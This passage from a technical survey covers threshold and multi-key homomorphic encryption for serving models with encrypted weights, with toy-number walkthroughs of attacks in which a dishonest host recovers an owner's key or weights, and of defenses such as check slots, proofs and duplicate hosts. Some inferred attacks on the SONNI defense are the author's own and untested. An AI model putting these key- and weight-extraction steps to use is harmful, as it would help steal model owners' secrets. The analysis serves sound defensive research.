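Even very large noise can fail to hide e if it has the wrong structure. Boneh and colleagues' 2018 scheme based on Shamir's secret sharing, the one that multiplies the modulus by (n!)³, also multiplies all the noise by (n!)², which turns the fractions among Shamir's multipliers into whole numbers. Cho, Kim and Lee found in *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing* that an attacker with all but one of the needed shares can use these whole numbers to separate e from the flooding noise.

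Suppose that, after removing common factors, the attacker sees 2·e + 7·f, and knows that e is between 0 and 6. If e is 3 and f is 5,000, the total is 35,006. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 6, whatever f is, so 2·e must also leave a remainder of 6, and the only possible e is 3. Once the attacker knows e for enough ciphertexts, it can solve for the key.

Cho and colleagues' attack works when e is small enough relative to limits that depend on the number of shareholders and the threshold. They also found that the original proof mistakenly left out one of Shamir's multipliers. Multiplying the ciphertext noise by (n!)⁴ repairs the proof, but they showed that the repaired scheme is still insecure with common libraries, which add ciphertexts without refreshing their noise. They recommend a noise-reducing step at every addition, which would slow the host down.

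Synchronous schemes, in which the shareholders know who is taking part, avoid these huge factors. In *On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Synchronized Decryptors*, Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé (2026) point out that nobody had properly defined security for such schemes, and they give two definitions. The weaker one allows any large enough group to decrypt, even if it is not the group named in advance, while the stronger one requires that any other group learns nothing.

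Researchers found efficient key-recovery attacks on the main schemes, including the one by Mouchet and colleagues, even under the weaker definition. This matters for a model owner who wants any three of five companies to be able to decrypt, because the Mouchet scheme is the obvious way to do it with CKKS.

Their fix hides each share with a pseudorandom function, which turns a secret key and an input into a random-looking number. For example, each pair of shareholders can hold a common key. Both use it to compute the same number from the ciphertext and the list of participants, then one adds the number to its share and the other subtracts it.

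The shares in the earlier example were 4,936, −3,702 and 2,468. To hide them, each pair of shareholders agrees on a mask, which one adds to its share and the other subtracts. If the masks are 500 for the first and second shareholders, 2,000 for the first and third, and 3,100 for the second and third, the shares become 7,436, −1,102 and −2,632. They still add up to 3,702, but each one alone looks random. If someone outside the named group takes part, the masks do not cancel. Even when they cancel, the total still contains e, so the shareholders also need to add noise.

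### Removing the noise before anyone sees it

Exact schemes have another option. Because their messages are multiples of a fixed step, the parties can remove the noise while the result is still split between them, then reveal only the message. Hu, Liang and colleagues call their version "mask-then-open" in *Ajax*.

As an example, let q be 1,000 and the step 100, and suppose a decrypted value of 702 stands for the message 700 with noise 2. Two parties hold 450 and 252, which add up to 702. They also share a random number that neither knows, 30, in two forms:

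- modulo 100, as 80 and 50
- modulo 1,000, as 600 and 430

They remove the noise in two rounds:

1. Each party keeps the last two digits of its piece, 50 and 52, and adds its first piece of the random number. Modulo 100 this gives 30 and 2. They exchange these and add them up to get 32, which is the noise plus the random number.
2. The first party subtracts 32 from its original piece, 450. Both parties then add their second pieces of the random number, 600 and 430. Modulo 1,000 this gives 18 and 682. They reveal these, and the sum is exactly 700.

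Nobody sees the noise, which is 2 in this example. The method fails when the noise and the random number add up to 100 or more, which happens here for 2 of the 100 possible random numbers. The noise therefore still has to be small compared with the step, but the parties do not need to add extra noise.

Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues remove the noise with a more complex protocol that protects against malicious parties (*High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption*). It is fast because the parties prepare random material in advance. With the most efficient known method, this preparation takes about 4.5 MB of traffic per party for each decryption.

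*Efficient MPC-Based Modulus Conversion for Threshold FHE Decryption* (Damgård, Kolby and colleagues, 2026) also protects against malicious parties. It reduces this material from about 17,000 bits to 63 for a BFV ciphertext with a 64-bit modulus.

Noah's Ark and Cini and colleagues' Tulva still use flooding, but without slowing down the whole calculation. The host computes with ordinary settings, then moves the finished ciphertext to a much larger modulus before the shareholders add their noise. In Tulva's settings for 32 shareholders, the flooding noise is about 2^205 and the modulus 2^235. They are this large because the design allows for noise of up to 2^70, 64 bits of statistical security and 2^64 decryptions. Even so, a share for 256 four-bit messages is only 1 KB.

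The table compares tests with one-millisecond network round trips:

| Protocol | Parties decrypting | Online rounds | Time per decryption | Tolerates | Schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah's Ark | 4 | 1 | 316 ms | one malicious party | TFHE |
| Zyskind and colleagues | 4 | 5, including 2 for checks | 8.5 ms | three malicious parties | exact schemes, tested on TFHE |
| Ajax | 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.9 ms | one semi-honest party | tested on TFHE-like schemes |
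| Tulva | 4 of 8 | 1 | 1.7 ms | three parties pooling their shares | nearly all, but not ordinary CKKS |

The times are not directly comparable. Ajax's time is an average over batches of 20,000 ciphertexts, and Zyskind and colleagues took the Noah's Ark time from that paper's published results. Tulva's time excludes 130 milliseconds of preparation, which the host could do because it needs no secret key.

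Extra rounds add more delay when the shareholders are far apart. With ten-millisecond round trips, four parties take 55.6 milliseconds using the protocol of Zyskind and colleagues and 10.7 milliseconds using Tulva.

Tulva also works for much larger groups. When any 16 of 512 shareholders can decrypt together, each share takes 3.7 milliseconds to compute and combining the shares takes 0.5 milliseconds. Preparation beforehand takes half a second for one message and 31 seconds for 256. A model owner with a committee of five companies does not need 512 shareholders but would benefit from the single round.

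### What this leaves for CKKS

These fast protocols depend on a clear boundary between message and noise, which CKKS lacks. If a score comes out as 7.02, nobody can tell whether the 0.02 is noise or part of the score. Refreshing a ciphertext from an exact scheme reduces its noise to a small, fresh amount, but refreshing a CKKS ciphertext doesn't remove the noise.

Hu and colleagues say their approach also extends to CKKS, but they built and tested it for TFHE-like schemes. Applying it to CKKS would mean dropping the last digits of each score along with the noise. A score very close to a rounding boundary could still reveal something, because the noise determines which way it rounds.

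A more promising option is discrete CKKS, which uses the same ciphertexts as ordinary CKKS but allows only certain values. According to Cini and colleagues, a bootstrapping step could convert these ciphertexts to the form Tulva needs. This would suit a classifier, because a label is a whole number. The host would have to pick the highest score under encryption, which is slow, and then only the label would need decrypting. An owner who wants to return exact scores from ordinary CKKS still has to use flooding.

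### What the noise reveals about the weights

The noise can also reveal something about the weights to a user who does not try to recover the key. In the example of 1,000 × 0, suppose 1,000 is a weight and the user encrypted the 0, so the user knows that its own noise was 2. Dividing the noise in the answer, 2,004, by 2 gives 1,002, which is the weight plus a little noise.

Reading off the weights of a real network would be far harder than in this example, because the network mixes thousands of weights together and each division by the scale rounds away most of the noise from the previous step. But the final noise still depends on the weights, so a design that leaves it visible does not have circuit privacy.

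Kluczniak and Santato's *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) is the first formal study of this problem for schemes like CKKS. In their definition, an attacker wins if it can tell which of two calculations produced an answer when both should give the same result. They prove that flooding prevents this if the noise grows exponentially with the security level, and that an efficient attacker exists if the noise is substantially smaller.

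In multi-key and threshold CKKS, the attacker also sees decryption shares. Any scheme that meets the security definition for these shares provably provides circuit privacy too, so an owner can protect both its key and its weights with the same noise flooding.

Kluczniak and Santato also show that multi-key encryption needs about as much noise to hide a calculation as flooding an ordinary ciphertext does. Many cryptographers believed that encrypting the calculation under a second key, as a model owner does with its weights, would reduce the noise needed. Kluczniak and Santato call this a "myth". The encryption hides the weights from the host, but only the noise in the owner's share hides them from the user.

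The 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues has been criticised for advising only that the flooding noise should have a larger variance than the standard noise. The standard noise in that design has a standard deviation of 3.2, so an owner could follow the advice by using flooding noise with a standard deviation of 4, which would hide almost nothing.

The digit classifier's scores in that paper were accurate to about 32 bits, or one part in four billion. If choosing the right digit takes about five of those bits, 27 remain for flooding, well short of 40. The classifier's owner would have to compute at a larger scale or accept weaker protection.

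## What stops a host from having the weights themselves decrypted?

Noise flooding protects key holders when they help decrypt real answers. But the host chooses which ciphertexts to send them, and the key holders cannot see what is inside.

Chen and colleagues claim that a semi-honest host cannot learn the weights, even with a user's help. Their claim rests on IND-CPA security, in which the attacker never sees a decryption. But the owner makes a decryption share for every answer, and Sperling and Kulkarni showed how a malicious host can exploit this. The host sends the owner an encrypted weight in place of an answer, the owner computes its share, and a user working with the host finishes the decryption. They call this the "Silver Platter" attack because it delivers the exact weights with almost no effort. The owner doesn't notice the substitution, so the host can repeat it until it has the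 whole model.

An owner encrypts its weights because it does not trust the host, so it has little reason to trust the host to send only answers for decryption.

### What a dishonest host can send

In the two-key design with toy keys s_o = 3 for the owner and s_u = 5 for the user, q = 10,007 and a scale of 100, the host stores an encrypted weight as (3,742, 2,222, 0), with a zero in the user's position. If the host sends 2,222 to the owner, the owner's share is 3 × 2,222 = 6,666. Anyone who has that share can add 3,742 to get 10,408, which is 401 modulo q, and divide by the scale to find that the weight is about 4, without using the user's key.

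The owner could notice the zero or recognise the 2,222, so the host disguises both by adding encryptions of zero, as in blind decryption:

| | c0 | Owner's position | User's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weight | 3,742 | 2,222 | 0 |
| Zero under the user's key | 3,351 | 0 | 3,333 |
| Zero under the owner's key | 7,715 | 4,100 | 0 |
| Sum modulo 10,007 | 4,801 | 6,322 | 3,333 |

The sum looks like any other answer. It decrypts to 4,801 + 3 × 6,322 + 5 × 3,333 = 40,432, which leaves 404, the same weight with a little more noise.

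If the owner sends its share to the user over a private connection, the host now needs the user to pass on that share. It doesn't need the user's key, because it knows which zeros it added and can leave out the one under that key. It adds 3,742 and 7,715 to the owner's share of 18,966 and gets 30,423, which leaves 402. A host that has opened its own account receives the share directly.

A host could get all the weights and biases of a small model decrypted with few requests. The 2019 digit classifier used four ciphertexts for the convolution, eight for the weights of the first fully connected layer, and one for each remaining set of weights or biases, so fewer than twenty requests would be enough.

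The host can do even better by recovering the owner's key with a ciphertext that encrypts nothing useful. Suppose it puts 2,000 in the owner's position. The owner multiplies this by its key, 3, adds noise of 5, and returns 6,005. The host divides by 2,000 to get 3.0025, then rounds to 3 to recover the key.

In the real scheme, the host would send a polynomial with one large coefficient and zeros everywhere else. The owner's share is then its whole key multiplied by that coefficient, plus noise. Each coefficient of the key is −1, 0 or 1, so the host can round away the noise and read thousands of coefficients at once. After this one request, the host can decrypt every weight itself.

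Noise flooding does not prevent this. The owner has to leave room above the flooding noise for an answer of several bits, and a coefficient with three possible values needs less than two bits. Refusing ciphertexts that look odd does not help either, because the host can disguise them by adding the same encryption of zero as before. The owner then receives 6,100 instead of 2,000 and returns 18,305, which is 8,298 modulo 10,007. The host adds 7,715 to get 6,006 modulo 10,007, and dividing by 2,000 gives about 3, as before.

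### The same leak with an honest host

Wu and colleagues found that if the host only adds ciphertexts, the owner's share can reveal a weight even when nobody cheats. After such an addition, the weight (3,742, 2,222, 0) still has its 2,222 in the owner's position, so the share is again 6,666.

Their remedy is a mask that cancels only when both keys take part. Suppose the public keys are (−3,000, 1,000) for the owner and (−5,000, 1,000) for the user. The owner picks a secret random number, r = 3, and supplies its public key multiplied by r along with an encryption of r under its own key. The host then makes the two halves of the mask:

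1. It takes the multiplied public key, (−9,000, 3,000), and puts the 3,000 in the user's position. The user's key turns this half into −9,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 6,000.
2. It multiplies the encryption of r by the difference between the two public keys, −2,000. This gives (1,067, 980), which the owner's key turns into 1,067 + 3 × 980 = 4,007, the same as −6,000 modulo 10,007.

Adding both halves to the weight gives (5,816, 3,202, 3,000). With both keys, the 6,000 and −6,000 cancel and the result is 401 as before. The owner's share alone is now 9,606. Adding it to the original 3,742 gives 3,341, and adding it to the new c0 gives 5,415. Neither result contains any information about the weight. In the real scheme, the host splits the difference between the public keys into small digits to keep the noise low.

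The mask raised each round's traffic from 76.5 MB to 139.5 MB for the larger of two test networks and from 7 MB to 16 MB for the smaller. The second increase is slightly more than the doubling that Wu and colleagues give as the upper limit.

A malicious host can leave out the mask and send 2,222. Wu and colleagues prove security only against semi-honest parties and leave protection against malicious ones to future work.

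### Honest committees can be fooled too

*HE-OFT*, the system in which several organisations fine-tune a model together, includes a proof that sharing the key among several parties does not help them recognise a weight. The key holders have to decide whether to decrypt a ciphertext without knowing what it contains. Encrypted weights and encrypted answers look alike, so a key holder will help decrypt either almost equally often. A protocol in which the key holders decrypt whatever the server presents therefore cannot be secure against a malicious server.

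In HE-OFT, the secret is the model's final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. A malicious server can get a whole row decrypted in one request. With four classes, the entire layer fits in one ciphertext.

If any three companies in a committee of five can decrypt, a host that follows the protocol needs three dishonest members to get the weights. But a malicious host with its own user account can get them from three honest members doing their normal job. Raising the threshold to five does not help, because all five would respond.

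The malformed ciphertext also works when the key is split among shareholders. If they hold 4, −3 and 2, and the host sends them 2,000, their decryption shares are 8,000, −6,000 and 4,000. These add up to 6,000, which reveals the key, 3. Converting the result to the user's key, so that only the user can read it, doesn't prevent this if the host is also the user.

### Hiding check values among the answers

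Sperling and Kulkarni propose a defence called SONNI for the two-key design. The owner reserves a few slots of the ciphertext for test calculations whose results it already knows. Suppose the user needs d slots and the owner reserves m:

1. The user encrypts d numbers, leaves m slots at zero, and sends the ciphertext to the owner.
2. The owner puts secret random check values in the m empty slots and shuffles all the slots. It shuffles the model's weights in the same order. It also makes up random weights for the check slots, so that the host applies a function of the same form as the model to the check values.
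3. The host runs the calculation and sends the encrypted result to the owner and the user. It does not know which slots hold answers and which hold check results.
4. The owner multiplies the result by a list of random numbers, one per slot, and sends the user its share of the masked result.
5. The user finishes the decryption. The numbers in the answer slots are useless without the random list. The user rounds the numbers in the check slots and sends the owner a hash of them, a short fingerprint that should not reveal the numbers themselves.
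6. The owner calculates what the fingerprint should be. If it differs, the owner aborts and never reveals the random list. If it matches, the owner sends the list, and the user divides it out to get the answer.

The rounding is necessary because CKKS results contain noise, so the user's numbers never match the owner's exactly. The hash prevents a dishonest owner from reading the answer by claiming that the answer slots are check slots.

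A host that replaces one slot with a weight avoids the check slots with probability d/(d + m). If it steals k weights, one per answer, its chance of escaping detection is at most

(d/(d + m))^k

plus the negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash. Sperling and Kulkarni's own table assumes that the host takes all k weights in a single answer, which is riskier. The last column gives the value of the bound:

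| Check slots out of 1,024 | Weights stolen | Chance of escape, all in one answer | Chance of escape, one per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 512 | 3.1% | 13.5% |
| 32 | 10 | 72.0% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 128 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 32 | 512 | 7 in 100 billion | 9 in 100 million |
| 512 | 10 | 0.093% | 0.098% |

The main example is a model with 32,768 weights and two check slots, which take up 0.2% of the capacity. A host that steals one weight per answer has a 1.5 × 10^−28 chance of getting the whole model undetected.

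### How well do the check slots work?

That tiny probability applies to stealing every weight. Two of the 1,024 slots are checks, so each theft has a 1 in 512 chance of hitting one, and the owner catches the host after 512 requests on average. By then the host has about 500 weights, or 1.6% of the model, and it has about a one in seven chance of getting 1,000 before it is caught. Sperling and Kulkarni argue that losing a few weights does little harm, and that a hosting company would not risk its contract and a lawsuit for them. That is reasonable if the host can take only one weight at a time.

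The rounding may let the host take many more weights. This is an inference from the protocol's steps, not a published attack. Suppose the check rounds to two decimal places. The host computes the correct result and then adds one ten-thousandth of a weight to every slot. A weight of 4.2 adds 0.00042, which usually disappears when the user rounds the check results. But the user sees every digit in the answer slots. A user who has already sent the same prompt and received an honest answer can subtract that answer and multiply the difference by 10,000 to get 4.2.

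The owner would notice only if the small addition pushed a check result across a rounding boundary, which happens at most about 4% of the time for each check slot, or 8% for two. The host would therefore get more than 10,000 weights on average before the owner caught it, instead of about 500. Noise flooding makes the hidden digits harder to read, but the rounding step has to be much larger than the flooding noise, or honest answers would fail the check. The host can hide data in the gap between the two.

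The check also depends on the host not knowing which slots to avoid. Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, showed that a host can sometimes avoid those slots without learning where they are. In one of the schemes they attacked, which let a user check a server's work, half the slots hold check values and the other half hold copies of the user's number, m. With four slots, the contents might be (v1, m, m, v2). The server compares the slots under encryption and gets an encrypted list, (0, 1, 1, 0), that marks the repeated value. It multiplies a false result by this list and the correct result by the opposite list, (1, 0, 0, 1), and adds the two. Every check value then comes out right, and every copy of m gives the same false answer.

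This attack always succeeds if the server can do enough multiplications. Another scheme tried to prevent such attacks by allowing only one round of complex computation on each ciphertext, but Cheon and Jang still beat it with a probability of 70.2%. The scheme used ten check values, and they estimate that it would need 14,196 to reach its intended security.

Cheon and Jang did not examine SONNI, which does not repeat the user's number. But in the Silver Platter attack the user helps the host and can mark its own slots. Suppose the owner picks check values between −1 and 1, and the user fills all its slots with 1,000. The host divides the encrypted input by 1,000, squares the result, multiplies the square by the encrypted weights, and adds the product to the correct output. This adds the full weight in the user's slots, because (1,000/1,000)² = 1. In the check slots it adds at most a millionth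 of the weight, and rounding almost always hides that.

By this method, 33 requests would be enough for all 32,768 weights, with about a 3% chance of detection. This is also an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it. An owner could choose check values from a much wider range, but it would always be guessing because it cannot see what the user has encrypted.

Sperling and Kulkarni's security proof also assumes the host must guess which slots are safe. It doesn't cover malformed ciphertexts, and the owner sends its share before the check. The random list that the owner multiplies in first would keep the user from reading the key directly, but the proof doesn't show that this is enough.

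They acknowledge three limits:

- SONNI does not work with calculations that rotate the slots, because the shuffle puts the numbers in the wrong places. Many methods of multiplying a matrix by a vector rely on rotations, including the one in the 2019 digit classifier, so SONNI could not protect that network without changes.
- The shuffle uses extra multiplications, which use up more levels of the modulus.
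- When a check fails, the owner cannot tell whether the host or the user cheated. If the owner blacklists the host, a dishonest user could get an honest host banned.

The user has to know where the check slots are to compute the hash, and can tell the host. The owner therefore needs a new slot order for every request, and must encrypt and upload the weights again each time because they have to be in the same order. This upload is 18.5 MB per request for the digit classifier, and an owner would be unlikely to hire a host for a large model if it had to do this.

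The hash also protects the user less than it seems to. If two check results can each take a thousand rounded values, the owner can hash all million combinations in seconds to find the one that matches. An owner working with the host could use this to read answers.

### Proving that the host ran the model

The host could attach to each answer a short proof that it had run the model, like the proofs López-Alt and colleagues add to their protocol. The owner would make a decryption share only if the proof was valid, which would stop both disguised weights and malformed ciphertexts. The owner would then not need to hide check values.

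Such proofs rely on testing equations at random points. Suppose the host claims that

(3 + 2Y)(1 + 4Y) = 3 + 14Y + 8Y²

The owner can pick a random number for Y, such as 10, and check that 23 × 41 = 943 and that 3 + 140 + 800 = 943. If the host had claimed 15Y instead of 14Y, the second total would be 953. A false claim can match at only a few values of Y, so a host that does not know the value in advance will almost certainly fail the check. Further techniques reduce a whole calculation to a few tests like this.

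Dividing a ciphertext by the scale is harder to prove because it involves rounding. If the host divides 7,046 by 100, it should get 70 with a remainder of 46, and the owner can check that 70 × 100 + 46 = 7,046. But a dishonest host could claim 5 with a remainder of 6,546, which also satisfies the equation. So the host must also prove that the remainder is below 100. Each ciphertext contains thousands of remainders that need such a "range proof", and these proofs have been a major bottleneck.

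A 2025 scheme for CKKS took an estimated 25 seconds on up to 48 processor threads to prove a single multiplication. Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) improved on it in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* by having the host commit to the remainders in compact form instead of first spreading out thousands of them. They tested it on three small networks with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, which classified 4,096 samples at once and needed between 48 and 192 ciphertext multiplications.

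The range proofs took between 1 minute 24 seconds and 5 minutes 54 seconds on a single thread. For the largest network, the 2025 scheme would need an estimated 1 hour 20 minutes or more on 48 threads. Proving that the host connected the operations in the right order adds about 160 MB to the proof. Only the range proofs were measured in full, and the other parts were estimated from tests of their building blocks.

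For the largest network, the range proofs take about 1.8 seconds per multiplication. Chen and colleagues took 8 milliseconds for an ordinary single-key multiplication with polynomials of the same length. The machines and software differ, but proving a calculation still seems to take roughly 200 times as long as doing it.

It is less certain how well the owner could check the host's proofs. Each part of a proof takes at most about two seconds to check, but Cascudo and colleagues have not built a complete verifier. They also leave for later a zero-knowledge version, which would hide the prover's secrets from whoever checks the proof. They want this for companies that run their own unencrypted models. A host with encrypted weights has no secrets of its own, so a model owner could probably manage without it.

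The scheme covers single-key CKKS. Threshold ciphertexts have the same form, so the same method could work for a committee, and every member could check the same proof. In the two-key design, each multiplication leaves three products of keys to remove instead of one, so the host would have more to prove.

Some researchers have the server make the proof on the encrypted data itself, which can be faster. According to Cascudo and colleagues, this approach does not work with CKKS, and checking the proof requires decryption. It therefore does not suit a key holder who needs the proof to decide whether to decrypt.

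### Running the model twice

A simpler check is to have another host repeat the calculation. HE-OFT notes that the encrypted weights, the encrypted prompt, the evaluation keys and the public settings fully determine the result. Two honest hosts that run the same software on the same ciphertexts should therefore produce the same encrypted answer, noise included. The owner can compare the two encrypted answers and make a decryption share only if they match. If the design requires the host to add encryptions of zero, both hosts have to generate them from the same random seed.

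The second host sees only encrypted weights, so it learns no more than the first. Repeating every calculation doubles the computation, whereas a proof can take hundreds of times as long as the calculation itself. If the two hosts disagree, the owner can ask a third to settle which one cheated. The user should sign the encrypted prompt, so that a user who sends different versions to the two hosts cannot blame one of them.

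Repeating only a sample takes less work but protects less. If the owner checks one answer in a hundred, a host that sends disguised weights gets 99 requests through on average before it is caught. A single malformed ciphertext is enough to expose the owner's key, and that attack would succeed 99 times out of 100. Sampling might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it would do little to stop a host that has already decided to steal the model.

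The two hosts also must not work together, because they could then send the owner the same disguised weight. An owner who hires two hosts from different companies relies on them to stay independent, much like an owner who relies on a committee.

It would be awkward for the committee to repeat the host's calculation itself. HE-OFT points out that this takes the encrypted weights and the encrypted prompt, and its key holders have neither. If they were given both, companies that only have to multiply one polynomial by a key share would have to do all the work of a host. It is easier to have two hosts send their results to the committee, whose members compare them before decrypting.

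### Limiting what each answer can reveal

An owner can also accept that some requests may be dishonest and limit how much information each one can reveal. Limiting only the number of requests achieves little, because the host needs fewer than twenty to extract the digit classifier and only one malformed ciphertext to obtain the key.

Sending the user less makes a bigger difference. If the host first rearranges the answer so that each of the ten scores sits in one coefficient, the owner can send only those ten coefficients of its share. A malformed ciphertext then reveals ten coefficients of the key instead of all 16,384, so the host needs about 1,640 requests to recover the whole key. A limit on requests then helps if it covers all accounts together, because the host can open as many accounts as it likes.

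An owner who decrypts the answer and returns only the most likely of ten digits reveals even less, at most 3.3 bits per request. The classifier has about 55,000 weights, so at 8 bits each the host would need at least 130,000 requests to extract them. The key is a better target because it is smaller. In the design of Chen and colleagues, each of its coefficients is 0 or 1, so it contains only 16,384 bits, and 5,000 requests might be enough to extract it. The owner therefore has to change the key well before the host has made that many requests.

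Having the owner inspect results would put the user's privacy at risk. In the two-key design, the owner could decrypt an answer only if the user sent its own share. This would allow the same attack in reverse, because the host could present the user's encrypted prompt as an answer and the user's share would let the owner decrypt it. Sperling and Kulkarni reject owner inspection for this reason.

Inspection can also miss a theft, because ten weights look much like ten scores and the host can scale them to a plausible size. Returning only a label protects the owner better than inspection does.

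*PrivDNN* (2026), which encrypts only the most important parts of a network, has the key holder do part of the computation. The data owner runs the network, and the model owner holds the key and decrypts intermediate results. A dishonest data owner could send encrypted weights for decryption instead, which PrivDNN calls a "weight-stealing attack". To prevent this, the model owner keeps part of the next layer's weights secret, applies them to whatever it decrypts, and returns only the result. A data owner who sends in encrypted weights therefore gets back a mixture of them.

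The data owner can defeat this protection by first learning the secret weights. It can encrypt numbers of its choice, send them in, and compare the results. If the secret layer only multiplied and added, sending a 1 in one position and zeros in the others would reveal the weights for that position. A layer that also applies a nonlinear step is harder to work out, but the data owner can send as many chosen inputs as the model owner allows.

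## Could any of these designs serve a language model today?

None of these designs could serve a language model at the speed of a conversation today. The experiments with key holders, noise and check values mostly used small networks, such as the 2019 digit classifier with 55,000 weights. The usual test for encrypted language models is the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which has about 150,000 times as many weights. Several teams have run it on encrypted prompts, but with the weights in plaintext.

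### How fast is a language model on an encrypted prompt?

A language model first processes the whole prompt to produce the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, reusing a store of results from earlier tokens (the key-value cache).

Most of the recent progress is in the first stage. Themis, the system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, took 366 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens on one Nvidia H100 GPU. *Cerium* took 43 seconds on eight newer B200 GPUs. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) handled prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, but encrypted only the last 128. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that method with software that automatically plans how to divide the work among GPUs.

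| System | Model | GPUs | Time to process 128 encrypted tokens | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 366 s | plaintext |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s | plaintext |
| *Cerium* | Llama 3 8B | 8 H100 | 62 s | plaintext |
| *Cerium* | Llama 3 8B | 8 B200 | 43 s | plaintext |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 8 H100 | 25.3 s | plaintext |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s | plaintext |

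More GPUs help less and less. A single RTX PRO 6000 took 85.3 seconds, so eight of them were only four times as fast.

Encrypted inference is still far slower than ordinary inference. Cerium took 370 seconds on one H100 for a prompt that the same GPU processes in 0.03 seconds without encryption, or about 12,000 times as long. This is consistent with Al Badawi and colleagues' estimate of a slowdown of four orders of magnitude. Only four of the 20 systems they surveyed keep the whole prompt encrypted while running a standard model without retraining it or replacing any of its parts.

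Generating the rest of the answer is slower still. Park and colleagues needed 33 seconds per token on their eight GPUs, so an answer of 200 tokens would take almost two hours. Their later slides give 15 seconds for the first token on eight RTX 5090s and one second for each further token. The one-second figure looks too low. It may be the time for a single block, since their paper reports about one second for each of the model's 32 blocks.

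Two other systems focus on this stage. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) stores and extends the key-value cache under encryption, and generates a token of Llama 3 8B in under 100 seconds on a GPU. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than *Cachemir*. Much of the saving is in softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax computes an exponential for every score, which suits CKKS because the host can do thousands at once. It then divides by their sum, a single number, and a TFHE lookup table handles that step faster. For 1,024 scores, moving only the division to TFHE cut the time from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds. Both systems keep the weights in plaintext on the server.

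### What would encrypted weights add?

Encrypted weights would slow down the most common operation in the model. In Themis, every product with a weight matrix multiplies a ciphertext by known numbers, and only two products in each block's attention step multiply ciphertexts by each other. With encrypted weights, the weight products would also multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, and the host would have to remove the extra key terms by key switching. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes such products as needing substantially more computation, and Zama describes them as orders of magnitude slower. The host can reduce the extra work by adding up many products before it switches keys once, which *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes as a standard trick. Bootstrapping, often the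 slowest part, would take no longer under a single key, so the whole model would slow down by a smaller factor than its weight products.

Multiplying by the weight matrices is a large part of the work. In *MOAI*'s (2026) breakdown of Llama 3 8B, it takes about 18 of the 24 seconds per layer when the weights are plaintext. The weight matrices are also much bigger than the encrypted matrices that current systems multiply. In Park and colleagues' prompt stage, attention multiplies 32 pairs of 128 × 128 matrices at a time. One of Llama 3's weight matrices is 4,096 × 14,336, with 112 times as many entries as 32 of those matrices combined.

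Memory could be an even bigger obstacle. Cerium's layout repeats each weight many times to save rotations, and the encoded weights of Llama 3 8B would fill 112 TB. Because the repeats form regular patterns, Cerium can store each value once and shrink this to 982 GB. Encrypted weights can't be shrunk this way because ciphertexts look random. With the same layout, they would take about 224 TB, since a ciphertext consists of two polynomials and an encoded plaintext is only one. A layout with fewer repeats would need less memory but more rotations.

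A newer scheme called GL multiplies encrypted matrices directly, which CKKS cannot do. But Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) point out in *Terrazzo* that its keys and ciphertexts are so large that a straightforward GPU version would need terabytes of memory even for small language models. Their framework is designed to reduce the memory needed.

Encrypted weights would also undo a shortcut that Park and colleagues use. They can process thousands of non-sensitive context tokens at ordinary speed because the host has both the tokens and the weights in plaintext. If the weights were encrypted, everything computed from the context would be encrypted too, and the host would have to process all 4,096 tokens under encryption, which is slower.

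The other shortcut is for the user's computer to look up each prompt token in the model's embedding table, which gives 4,096 numbers per token, and encrypt those numbers. But the table is part of the weights. In Llama 3 8B, it covers 128,256 possible tokens and holds about 525 million numbers, or 6.5% of the model. The owner could publish the table and give up the secrecy of that part. Otherwise, for each token, the user could encrypt a list of 128,256 numbers, with a 1 at the token's position and zeros elsewhere, and the host would multiply this list by the encrypted table. Each prompt token would then take up four ciphertexts instead of a fraction of one.

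### How much data would the owner handle per token?

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the next token of its answer depends on those scores. Suppose the host sends all the scores for decryption. The following figures are only an illustration, because none of these experiments measured decryption by a separate model owner.

Take 128,000 scores and ciphertexts with 32,768 slots. The scores fill four ciphertexts. Their polynomials have 65,536 coefficients each, and with the 70-bit modulus that leaves room for noise flooding, one polynomial takes up

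65,536 × 70 bits = 4.6 million bits, or about 0.57 MB

The owner receives one polynomial from each ciphertext and returns a share of the same size. This takes 2.3 MB in each direction per token, or 2.3 GB in each direction for a 1,000-token answer. In the two-key design, the user downloads the owner's share and two more polynomials per ciphertext from the host, a total of 6.9 GB for the same answer. That would be a lot to download on a phone.

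At today's speeds the owner would barely notice this traffic. With one token every 33 seconds, 2.3 MB per token is about 70 KB per second for each user. It would become a problem only if encrypted inference became as fast as ordinary inference. At 20 tokens per second, the owner would have to handle 46 MB per second in each direction for each user.

A CKKS slot can hold a complex number, so the host can halve the traffic by putting one score in the real part and another in the imaginary part. The scores then fit into two ciphertexts.

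Switching the finished answer to a smaller ring, meaning shorter polynomials, saves no more space while every slot holds a score that the user needs. The host computes with long polynomials because a deep calculation needs a large modulus, but a finished answer does not. Chen and colleagues allowed a modulus of 218 bits for polynomials with 8,192 coefficients, so 4,096 should be enough for 70 bits. The host can shorten the polynomials with a ring switch, which ROSETTA uses to split one large ciphertext into several small ones. But sixteen ciphertexts with 4,096 coefficients take up as much space as one with 65,536.

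It saves a great deal once the host has chosen the token itself. The answer is then one number below 128,256, which fits into a single small ciphertext:

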